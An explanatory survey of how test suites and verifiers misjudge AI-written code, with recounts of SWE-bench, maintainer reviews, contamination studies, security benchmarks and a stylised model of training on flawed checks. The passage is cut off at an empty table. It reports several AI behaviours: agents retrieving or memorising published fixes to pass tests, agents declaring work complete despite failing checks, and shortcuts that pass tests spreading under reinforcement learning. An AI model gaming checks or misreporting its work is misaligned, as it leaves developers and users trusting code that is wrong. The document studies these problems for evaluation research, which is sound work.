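Someone could test for insecure code with hostile input and for slow code with a time limit, but only after deciding that security and speed were part of the task. Readability has no obvious test. Experts overlook such requirements too. Liu and colleagues found three reference solutions in HumanEval that were too slow on inputs of reasonable size. In real projects, the task description may leave out part of what was intended. *The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen team, gives examples of tasks whose instructions refer to private Slack discussions that an agent cannot read.

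Tests can also encode the wrong behaviour. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions, ten of them errors of logic. One solution, meant to check whether a date is valid, used the condition "month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30" to reject impossible days in 30-day months. Python groups "and" before "or", so "day > 30" applied to every month, and the function rejected 31 December. None of the benchmark's original tests revealed this. A test for 31 December based on the reference solution would have accepted programs with the same mistake and rejected correct ones. The Qwen team found tests that required programs to reproduce a typing error in the expected output.

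The software that runs the tests can also be at fault. Wu and colleagues describe an early program-repair experiment in which the repaired PHP interpreter was used to help evaluate its own tests.

Work can also pass a check when invalid reasoning leads to a correct final answer. For example, a problem might ask for the greatest number of regions you can cut a disc into by joining five points on its edge with straight lines. A solver works out that one, two, three and four points give 1, 2, 4 and 8 regions, assumes that the number always doubles, and answers 16, which is correct and matches the key. But six points give 31 regions, not 32, because the formula is C(n, 4) + C(n, 2) + 1, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points from n. The solver took a few matching cases as proof of a general rule, which is the same mistake as taking a passed test suite as proof that a program is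 correct.

A better answer key would not catch the poor reasoning, because the answer is correct. The reasoning does no harm to someone who only needs to know about five points, but it matters if the solver will face other problems. A model in RLVR always will, and the reward for the right answer also reinforces the unjustified guess.

### How many accepted patches are wrong?

HumanEval tasks are single functions, and the models that Liu and colleagues tested are now old. Other researchers have since strengthened the tests for SWE-bench and recounted how many patches pass. Wu and colleagues point out that when the patches stay the same, extra tests can only reduce the number accepted or leave it unchanged. A lower score is therefore unsurprising, and it is more useful to know how many patches the new tests reject and whether those patches are really wrong.

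Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, had GPT-4o write new tests and looked for accepted patches that gave different results from the developers' fix. Two of the researchers then reviewed each disagreement. They found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and 92 of the 584 patches that had passed on those tasks (15.7%) were wrong. In SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 tasks, they found inadequate tests in 23 tasks, and 170 of the 599 patches that had passed on them (28.4%) were wrong. These percentages cover only the tasks with inadequate tests, so they overstate the error rate for the whole benchmark.

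They also found a fault in the program that reads the test results. If a log entry ran over two lines, the program could mistake a description for a test's name and miss the real one. A corrected version exposed 79 wrongly accepted patches in Verified and 64 in Lite. Allowing for overlap, the new tests and the corrected program together exposed 345 such patches.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examines all 877 accepted patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench normally runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. Wang and colleagues also ran the projects' other tests, and 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed.

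They then used differential testing, which runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results. Their tool, PatchDiff, prompts a language model to write tests that pass with the developers' fix and fail with the agent's patch, or the reverse. It runs each test 20 times on both versions to remove those whose results vary by chance.

For example, the mathematics library SymPy had a bug in one mode that rejected an ordinary point with an error about imaginary coordinates, though it had none. An agent's patch removed the error by turning off the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode. The patch passed SWE-bench's tests, but SymPy would now accept points whose coordinates really were imaginary. PatchDiff generated a test with such a point, and only the developers' version rejected the point.

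PatchDiff found different behaviour in 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). A difference is not necessarily an error, though Li and colleagues cite this figure as the share of incorrect patches. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They could not decide about the other 51 because the issues did not specify the behaviour in question. One of the undecided patches fixed a bug that had stopped users from saving a figure. A reloaded figure had access to its drawing surface with the developers' fix but not with this patch, and nobody had specified whether it should.

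From this sample, they estimate that about 11% of all the accepted patches were wrong, counting none of the undecided patches as errors. Counting all of them as errors would raise the estimate to about 31%, so most of the uncertainty comes from missing requirements, which further testing cannot supply.

The largest retest of accepted patches is in *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which covers 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. The system first writes tests for code that is connected to the fix but that existing tests do not run. It then has a language model write plausible but wrong fixes that pass the tests, and adds tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 patches (19.8%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved the agent from first place to fifth.

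The initial set of generated tests newly rejected at least one patch in 190 tasks. Covering the unexecuted lines raised that number to 198, and the second stage, which added tests aimed at wrong fixes, raised it to 251. As with HumanEval, tests designed around likely mistakes found more errors than tests designed to run more code.

The recounts on Verified give very different figures, partly because they measure different things:

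| New check | Accepted patches examined | Share rejected or judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost's added tests, rerun for *SWE-ABS* | 11,041 | 1.0% |
| The projects' other developer tests | 877 | 7.8% |
| Differential testing, human judgement and the other developer tests | 877 | About 11% (estimate) |
| SWE-ABS, leaving out 53 doubtful tasks | 11,041 | 15.2% |
| SWE-ABS, after correcting those tasks' tests | 11,041 | 19.8% |

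A stronger test suite can also be wrong, as the 53 doubtful tasks show. The researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that some tests in those 53 required details specific to the developers' fix, so they would have rejected other correct fixes. The researchers rewrote or removed these tests before the final count. They call all 2,184 rejected patches incorrect, but they classified the errors in only 100. Of those, 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

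Li and colleagues screened their tests more strictly and found a smaller effect. They rewrote the developers' fix without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables, and discarded any new test that the rewritten fix failed. The remaining 1,014 tests lowered the scores of ten leading agents by 4.2% to 9.0%.

The evidence for Verified therefore suggests that at least one in ten accepted patches was wrong, and perhaps as many as one in five. That range is for agents from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may make fewer mistakes or different ones. Harder tasks alone do not solve the problem. On 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where the best agent scored only 45.9%, the SWE-ABS tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on Verified.

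## How far does passing tests fall short of usable software?

Stricter tests can reveal wrong behavior in a patch that passed earlier tests, but a project may not want even a patch that behaves correctly. An open-source project's *maintainers* are the developers who review proposed changes and merge the ones they accept into its main code. They also consider whether other people can read the change, whether it follows the project's conventions, and whether it disrupts something that no test covers. The most direct way to measure this gap is to show maintainers changes that passed the tests and ask which they would merge.

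### What maintainers accept

In a study METR published in March 2026, four maintainers from three of the twelve SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 changes by five models. The oldest model was from mid-2024, and the newest were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes covered 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench's grader had passed 265 of them and failed the other 31, which METR used to look for false negatives.

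Maintainers sometimes reject good work, so METR measured how strict these four were by giving them 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose changes were accepted on 34% of tasks would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this correction, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below their automated scores. The uncorrected gap was 34.9 points, so nearly a third of it came from the reviewers' general strictness. According to METR, maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after the correction.

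The correction is uncertain because the 68% comes from only 47 human fixes, which gives it a sampling error of about 13 points either way. METR's published intervals leave this error out. If the true rate were at either end of that range, the average gap would be roughly 16 or 30 points, which is still large.

Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that the maintainers were equally strict with good changes written by people and by AI. To encourage this, METR did not tell them which changes were AI-written. They may sometimes have guessed, since the human fixes were already in the projects' code and AI-written code often has a recognisable style. But if they had often recognised the human fixes, they would probably have accepted more than 68% of them.

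The maintainers rejected some changes mainly because they were verbose or ignored the project's standards, some because they broke other code, and some because they did not fix the reported problem even though they had passed the tests. Style explains only part of the gap, since METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors, as quoted in The Decoder's article *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

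The reasons also changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more cases where it passed without solving the problem. More of Claude Opus 4's failures were only about code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the maintainers judged its code substantially worse.

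METR also checked whether the maintainers were rejecting changes over minor problems. It asked them how close each change was to being mergeable and counted anything above 80% as a success. About 85% of the human fixes met this standard. By this standard, the models' scores were still only about half their automated scores.

The models' 50% time horizons are also shorter when maintainers judge the work. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when graded automatically and about 8 minutes when graded by maintainers. Both figures are rough because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified do not vary enough in length to fit the curve well.

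It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. Across all five models, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but this estimate depends heavily on which data METR includes:

| Data included | Average gap, in points | Growth of the gap, in points per year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All models and projects | 24.2 | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Only models that led the field at release | 20.6 | 4.1 (12.1) |
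| scikit-learn only | 18.3 | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only | 43.1 | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap appears in every row, but in scikit-learn it seems to have been shrinking. METR accordingly treats the trend as weak evidence.

METR does not present the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after review. Better prompting might have fixed many of the quality problems. The review also differed from normal practice. The maintainers could not run their usual automated checks, which made it harder for the agents to pass, but METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which made it easier.

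A maintainer's approval does not prove quality either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined AI-written changes meant to make software faster. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, nine brought no significant gain or made the main workload slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so they could not show that the change worked.

### Repairs after the tests pass

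METR's *Research Update*, a smaller, earlier study published in August 2025, shows how much work can remain. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. The projects' own developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. Unlike in the later study, the agent also had to write tests and documentation.

The agent passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its changes by hand and judged that none could be merged as it stood. They looked for five kinds of problem:

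| Problem | Share of the 11 changes that failed the tests | Share of the 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Errors in formatting or types | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Core function, which the developers' tests were written to check, was the only area where changes that passed did better than changes that failed. On the other four kinds of problem, both groups did about equally badly, though only four changes passed, which is too few to reveal a modest difference.

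METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make each of the 15 changes mergeable. For the four that had passed the tests, the average was 26 minutes and the shortest estimate was 15. That average is about a third of the time a developer had taken to do the whole task, so the agent's work could still save time, but much less than passing the tests suggests. These are rough estimates by METR's staff, who did not write the original code.

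Zero out of 15 is a much worse result than the March study's, perhaps because the tasks were much larger. The human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in March. Both projects also have higher standards for documentation and testing than many companies do. METR thinks it somewhat unlikely that such standards will matter less once AI systems maintain the code themselves, because documentation and tests become more useful as a project grows.

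### Tests that reject correct work

Errors in the other direction make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's February 2026 audit covered 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%), or about 16% of the full 500. The true share of flawed tasks in the full benchmark may be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

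The most common flaw was a test that required particular details of the developers' solution. In one task, for example, the test required a function named "get_annotation". The task comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code and includes a tool for drawing diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that the tool ignored type hints, which are notes that state what kind of value a variable holds. For a parameter written as "a: str = None", the user wanted the diagram to show something like "a : String".

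A programmer could add this in many ways, but the tests import the developers' own function by name. A model could therefore produce exactly the diagrams the user wanted and still fail, unless it used the same function name by chance or from memory.

In 18.8% of the tasks, the tests covered behaviour that the description never mentioned. For example, the description of one SymPy task mentions only that a function for finding roots in modular arithmetic leaves out the root zero. The developers had fixed that problem and two others in the same change, and the tests check all three. Models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

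METR found far fewer such errors in its March study. The maintainers reviewed 31 changes that the grader had rejected, covering 27 issues, and found a valid change for only one issue. This only weakly contradicts OpenAI's result, because METR's sample was small and not random, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of nearly one in five. OpenAI also chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests should be most common. If METR missed some valid changes, maintainers would have accepted more of the models' work than METR assumed, and the true gap would be a little smaller.

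### Remembered solutions

A model can pass an unfair test if it has seen the developers' solution during training. Researchers call this *contamination*, and it is hard to avoid when the tasks and their solutions are public. OpenAI noticed it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a note that Django may have added such a parameter in version 4.1 or 4.2.

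OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its prompts to find out what they had memorized. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini reproduced the description, the corrected line of code and its position in the file. This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but not how much this raised their scores.

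Faulty tests and contamination together make high scores hard to interpret. If no model could solve the 82 flawed tasks without inside knowledge, the highest score achievable through skill alone would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so further gains might have come from memory as easily as from skill. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer set with longer tasks.

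OpenAI withdrew that recommendation less than five months later, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026). The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 of the tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of all 731), and a separate review by five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests.

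If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, since the sound tasks account for at most 70 points. A model can pass a broken task honestly, either by guessing what the tests require or because the tests check too little, but it can also remember the answer or look it up. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain found that Claude Opus 4.8's score on Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when the agent could no longer reach the published fixes.

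The reviewers disagreed most about tests that let incomplete work pass. The agents named this as the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. Both figures may be too low, because the reviewers examined only flagged tasks, and an undeserved pass draws less attention to a task than a failed attempt does. Pro scores also fell under the stronger tests of *SWE-ABS*, which suggests that undeserved passes are common.

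Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that anyone who publishes a ranking should also publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. The second score would be especially useful for SWE-bench Pro, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If a model loses ten points to unfair tests and gains ten from remembered fixes, its total is the same as if neither error had occurred.

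### Code that works but is insecure

Few people who ask for a new feature mention security, and ordinary tests rarely check it. To measure how often agents take care of it unasked, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark called SusVibes. (*Vibe coding* means describing what a program should do and accepting an AI's code with little or no review.)

The researchers started with past changes that fixed a security hole in an open-source Python project. For each, they took the version before the fix, deleted the feature that contained the hole, and asked an agent to write the feature again. The request described only what the feature should do. One set of tests then checked whether the feature worked, and another checked whether it was secure. The original insecure code had to pass the first set and fail the second, which confirmed that the two sets measured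 different things.

Claude 4 Sonnet with SWE-agent did best on functional tests among the 12 combinations of model and agent program. It produced working code for 57.0% of the 186 tasks, but the code was both working and secure for only 11.8%, so nearly four in five of its working solutions had a security hole.

One of them was a Django function that checks a password against the stored one. This check takes a measurable amount of time, so when a password is missing or unusable, Django's secure version runs a dummy check to make the reply take about as long as usual. The agent's version gave the right answer but returned it immediately, so an attacker could time the replies to find out which usernames exist. A test that checks only the answers would not detect this.

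Zhao and colleagues had already included a general security reminder in these runs. Telling the agent exactly which type of weakness to avoid raised the share of solutions that both worked and were secure to only 15.1%, and the share that worked, secure or not, fell slightly. When the agent had to identify the likely weaknesses itself, the share that both worked and were secure rose to 14.5%, but the share that worked fell from 57.0% to 50.0%.

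Newer models write working code much more often, but most of it is still insecure on tests of this kind. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turned 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages into 450 tasks, in which an agent had to rewrite a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project. Six models from 2026 produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 did best on security, producing code that was both working and secure for 25.1% of the tasks.

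In one task, Kimi K3 rebuilt a service that imports archives of data in a text format called YAML. It wrote 33 checks, fixed a bug they revealed, and passed all 14 functional tests, but it failed all four security tests. The standard YAML loader it used lets a file specify what kind of object the program should create, so a malicious file may be able to make the server run harmful code. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted loader and passed all the tests.

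Models most often avoided the weaknesses that careful programming prevents anyway. Across the six models, 34% of attempts at memory-safety tasks produced code that worked and was secure, for example because it checked that it stayed within the bounds of an array. For tasks about exposing private information, the figure was below 1%. To avoid that mistake, a programmer has to know which information is private, and the request didn't specify that.

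Some of the insecurity may come from memorized code. Security experts who read 120 failed attempts found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the project's original code, including its vulnerability. Memorizing published code can help a model pass SWE-bench tests, but it can hurt the model when that code was wrong.

Unlike in SusVibes, reminding the models about security helped a good deal. Wu, Ge and colleagues added one sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities and reran four of the models. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working and secure solutions rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, two other models gained 16 or 17 points, and DeepSeek's gained one. The share of working solutions changed by about three points at most. For three of the models, then, part of the gap arose because the original prompt hadn't asked for secure code, although more than half of the solutions were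 still broken or insecure with the reminder.

Both benchmarks use only features that a human developer once implemented insecurely, so these percentages don't estimate how much ordinary AI-written code is insecure. The developers who first wrote those features would have scored zero on security. The results do show that passing functional tests gives little assurance of security where mistakes are most likely.

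### Agents that build on their own code

Most benchmarks grade a change once and then discard it. In real projects, later work depends on earlier changes, so a poor design can pass its tests and still make new features harder to add. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, measured what happens when agents have to build on code they wrote earlier.

The benchmark has 69 tasks, each a series of 5 to 15 requests with a time limit of two to four hours per request. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua 5.1 and then upgrades it version by version to 5.5. The agent starts each new request from the code it has already written, and most graders also retest the requirements of earlier requests. An agent solves a task only if it passes every request.

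The strongest of nine models, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the steps but solved only 18.5% of the tasks. On 38 of the 69 tasks, no model succeeded in any of four attempts. Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a success and 14.1% of steps that followed a failure.

The figures don't establish that bad early code ruins later work, because any chain of demanding steps is hard to complete. If Claude Opus 5.5 had passed each step independently 56.8% of the time, it would have completed about 1% of eight-step chains, well below the actual 18.5%. Successes and failures come in runs partly because some tasks are easier and some models stronger. An uncorrected bug can also make the code fail the same retest at every later step. To isolate the effect of an agent's own code, researchers would have to give the agent a correct solution to the earlier steps and measure how much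 better it did on the next one. Zeng and colleagues leave that experiment to future work.

In their records of how agents stopped, only 12% of failed steps ran close to the time limit. In 52%, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, it reported failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, usually with about an hour left.

Agents typically stopped when their own tests or the public sample tests passed. In one case, a web page layout program written by Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but gave the wrong size to floating elements, the boxes that text flows around. Two public tests covered these elements, compared with 22 hidden tests. Successful attempts at the same steps more often compared their output with an independent standard, such as an official test suite or the original program's behaviour.

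### How much applies to the models of late 2026?

METR's two reviews cover models from 2024 and 2025, so subtracting 24 points from a current model's score is not a reliable way to estimate how much of its work is usable. Joel Becker, a co-author of the March study, pointed out that with AI capabilities doubling every three to six months, even a tenfold gap can close quickly. At that rate, the maintainers' horizon would grow from 8 to 50 minutes within 8 to 16 months, though the automated horizon would also have grown by then. This estimate assumes that maintainers' verdicts improve as fast as test scores, which METR's trend data cannot confirm.

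Newer models seem to be more useful in practice. METR found in early 2025 that AI tools slowed down experienced open-source developers, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data that suggest a material speedup with recent models. The real effect was probably larger than the raw data show, because some developers declined to take part or left out some of their work.

On harder work, models still usually fall short of maintainers' standards. The AI company Cognition had more than 20 maintainers write criteria for whether they would merge a change. According to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), the best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, met them on 13.4% of the hardest tasks. Cognition selected those tasks for difficulty, so the figure can't be compared directly with METR's, and it doesn't show how often a current model's routine bug fixes are good enough to merge.

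The evidence on security and on long chains of work is more recent, covering models released in 2026, and shows wide gaps in both. It suggests that part of each gap would close if users asked for more than working code and had agents check their results against something other than the agents' own tests. Many users will do neither, so scores for work done without these instructions are still relevant.

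Better code from a model also does not guarantee more finished software. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) summarises a study of more than 700 software firms in which coding agents significantly increased the amount of code developers produced, but not the amount of software the firms shipped. We would expect this if people still had to review and repair most of the extra code, though a firm's output also depends on decisions unrelated to code quality, such as which products to build.

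## What happens when a model is optimised against an imperfect check?

A test suite that accepts one in every twenty wrong patches does limited harm if a developer uses it to grade a single patch. It does more harm when the developer uses it to choose among many attempts, or to train the model that makes them, because both methods favour any patch that passes, including wrong ones. The share of passing patches that are wrong can grow while the scores improve.

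### Choosing among many attempts

Suppose each of a model's attempts at a problem is right with probability p. The verifier accepts every right attempt, but it also accepts a wrong one with probability f. A fraction p of all attempts is then right and accepted, and a fraction (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted attempts that are right, known as the *precision*, is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

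For a verifier that accepts 5% of wrong attempts, this gives:

| Chance that an attempt is right | Share of accepted attempts that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 17% |

The verifier is equally good in all three rows, but on the hardest problem the model makes 99 wrong attempts for every right one, and about five of those 99 pass.

More attempts do not raise these figures. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analyses a system that makes N attempts and submits one of the accepted ones at random. The chance of submitting a right answer is the precision multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ, where s is the probability that the verifier accepts a single attempt. The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt. It rises towards 1 as N grows, so the chance of submitting a right answer cannot exceed the precision.

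In the bottom row of the table, s is about 6%. With ten attempts, the system submits a right answer 8% of the time and a wrong one 38%. With a hundred attempts, the figures are 17% and 83%. At least one of the hundred attempts is right 63% of the time, but the verifier cannot distinguish right attempts from the wrong ones it also accepts.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on simple programming tasks. They used HumanEval's original tests as the verifier and the much larger EvalPlus suite to decide which accepted programs were correct. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

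They also found that the share of wrong programs among those returned grew with the number of attempts allowed. Later attempts at a problem are no worse than the first, but allowing more attempts adds more returned programs for hard problems, and these are more often wrong. Suppose half the problems in a benchmark have a 50% solve rate, half have a 1% solve rate, and f is 5%. With one attempt per problem, most of the returned programs are for easy problems, and 87% of all returned programs are right. With a hundred attempts per problem, the verifier accepts a program for almost every problem, and only 56% of the returned programs are right.

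A user who loses more from a wrong answer than from no answer should limit how many attempts the model makes. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, an accepted answer is worth having only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. If the check passes 5% of wrong answers, the model must solve the problem in more than one attempt in six to meet that threshold. When Stroebl and colleagues applied this four-to-one ratio to their data, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computing was free. The share of wrong programs rose steeply for some models and slowly for others, and the researchers could not explain why.

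The error rate f also depends on the model. Across 17 models on HumanEval, Iyengar found that the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Presumably a strong model's mistakes are closer to the right answer and so harder to catch. A developer who measured a test suite's error rate on an older model therefore can't assume the same rate for a newer one. These results are consistent with the finding that weaker models gain less from repeated attempts, because weaker models also write more wrong programs. If GPT-4o is right 85% of the time and Vicuna-7B 10%, about 5% of GPT-4o's accepted programs are wrong, compared with about 12% of Vicuna-7B's.

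Iyengar used 19 scoring models to check answers from two Llama models. With 16 of them, wrong answers from the stronger Llama model passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from the weaker one. The difference disappeared when Iyengar set a separate threshold for each Llama model, so that 90% of its right answers passed. This remedy requires a verifier that returns a score, so it can't be used with a pass-or-fail test suite.

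Consulting more verifiers does not always help either, because they may make the same mistakes. Iyengar examined about 11,000 wrong answers to mathematics problems that eight AI judges had assessed, and found that a third were accepted by at least six of the judges. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of hard science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, the same procedure cut that share by a quarter.

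### Training on the verdicts

When a developer trains on the verdicts, an error in the verifier can feed on itself.

Suppose 2% of a model's attempts use a shortcut that always passes the tests without doing the task. The other 98% are honest attempts, and 20% of those pass. After each round, the developer keeps only the attempts that passed and trains the model until its new attempts contain the same proportion of shortcuts as the ones kept. In the first round, 21.6% of all attempts pass, including the 2% that use the shortcut, so the shortcut's share rises to 2/21.6, or about 9%. Each further round multiplies the ratio of shortcuts to honest attempts by five, because a shortcut is five times as likely to pass.

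| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the shortcut | Attempts that pass | Attempts that pass honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 22% | 20% |
| 1 | 9% | 27% | 18% |
| 2 | 34% | 47% | 13% |
| 3 | 72% | 77% | 6% |
| 4 | 93% | 94% | 1% |

The model now completes far fewer tasks than it did before training, but a developer who watches only the pass rate would think it had become excellent.

How quickly the shortcut spreads depends on how hard the tasks are. If honest attempts passed 80% of the time, the shortcut's odds would grow by only a quarter each round, and its share would be about 5% after four rounds. Shortcuts therefore gain most on the difficult tasks that developers most need for training.

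This model of training leaves out several things, most importantly that honest work also improves with practice. If the honest pass rate were 20% in the first round, then 40%, 60% and 80%, the shortcut's share would reach about 35% after four rounds instead of 93%, and the model would complete more tasks than when it started. Real training also changes the model in much smaller steps. It can't reinforce a shortcut that the model never tries, and it only slightly reinforces one that works on few tasks. Developers may notice the shortcut and block it.

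The example also leaves out other factors that would make the problem worse. It treats the shortcut as fixed, but a real model may carry a shortcut from one task to another or find better ones. Training can also stop correcting the problem. Once 94% of attempts pass, about 62% of groups of eight contain only passes, and those groups give GRPO no training signal.

*The Verification Horizon* reports a similar pattern in a real run by the Qwen team. The pass rate of a model training on software tasks could keep rising while more and more of its passes involved suspicious behaviour, such as looking for the published fix. When the team counted those passes as failures, the model's performance fell sharply late in the run. For the version trained without monitoring, 41% of attempts on SWE-bench Verified passed with such behaviour and 36% passed without it. More than half the passes were therefore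 suspect, though suspicious behaviour does not prove that the model would otherwise have failed.

### Goodhart's law and hackable rewards

In the stylised example, 91% of passes came from honest work before training, so a pass was a good sign of honest work. After four rounds of training, less than 2% of passes came from honest work. The tests had not changed, but they had been informative about the attempts the model used to make, and training replaced those attempts with others.

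This is a case of Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The law now usually means that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It describes a tendency and doesn't specify which measures will fail or how badly.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea an exact form. They consider *policies*, which are complete rules for how a system acts in each situation, perhaps partly at random. A reward function R₁ gives each policy π an expected total reward J₁(π), and a second function R₂ gives it J₂(π). The two reward functions are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

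J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected score while lowering the expected true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is safe as long as the robot definitely cleans or definitely skips each room. It never ranks a set of rooms above one the owner prefers, though it may score two sets equally when the owner prefers one, or differently when the owner values them equally.

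That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, and only half the time, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The proxy scores the first robot higher, at an average of 0.5 against zero, but the owner gets an average of half a clean room from the first and a whole one from the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If all random policies are possible, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same reward. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward function increases fastest in one direction in the space of those frequencies. Unless the two directions are the same, some small change in the frequencies raises one reward and lowers the other. For the robot, one such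 change is to clean the attic slightly more often and the kitchen much less often. The problem remains even if we consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy.

The theorem is relevant to language models because they pick their tokens partly at random. Taken literally, the theorem implies that any test suite is hackable unless it ranks all possible models exactly as the user would.

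But this conclusion is weaker than it sounds, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge when they call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts a proxy as hackable even if the proxy disagrees with the true reward only about a policy that no training run would find, or only by an amount too small to matter. It also counts cases where the real result is excellent and the score is low, which are unlikely to cause trouble because training does not push models towards low scores. Skalse and colleagues say that a hackable reward is far from a guarantee of hacking. *The Verification Horizon* goes further when it cites their work to support the claim that reward hacking is an inevitable result of sustained optimisation, not a bug that can be patched.

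*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under the starting policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that scores best on it earns less true reward than the starting policy. The stylised example also meets this definition, because a model that always used the shortcut would pass every test and complete no tasks. The cleaning robot's second proxy may not meet it, because a robot that always cleans two rooms is better than most robots one might start with.

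### How often models take shortcuts

How much hacking to expect depends on the model, the tasks and what the agent can reach, so a developer can't work it out from either definition. The Qwen team closed several known leaks, for example by removing later changes from each project's history. It then reviewed a model's attempts at its training tasks and recorded seven kinds of suspicious behaviour. On average, 60.0% of attempts passed.

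| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
|---|---|---|
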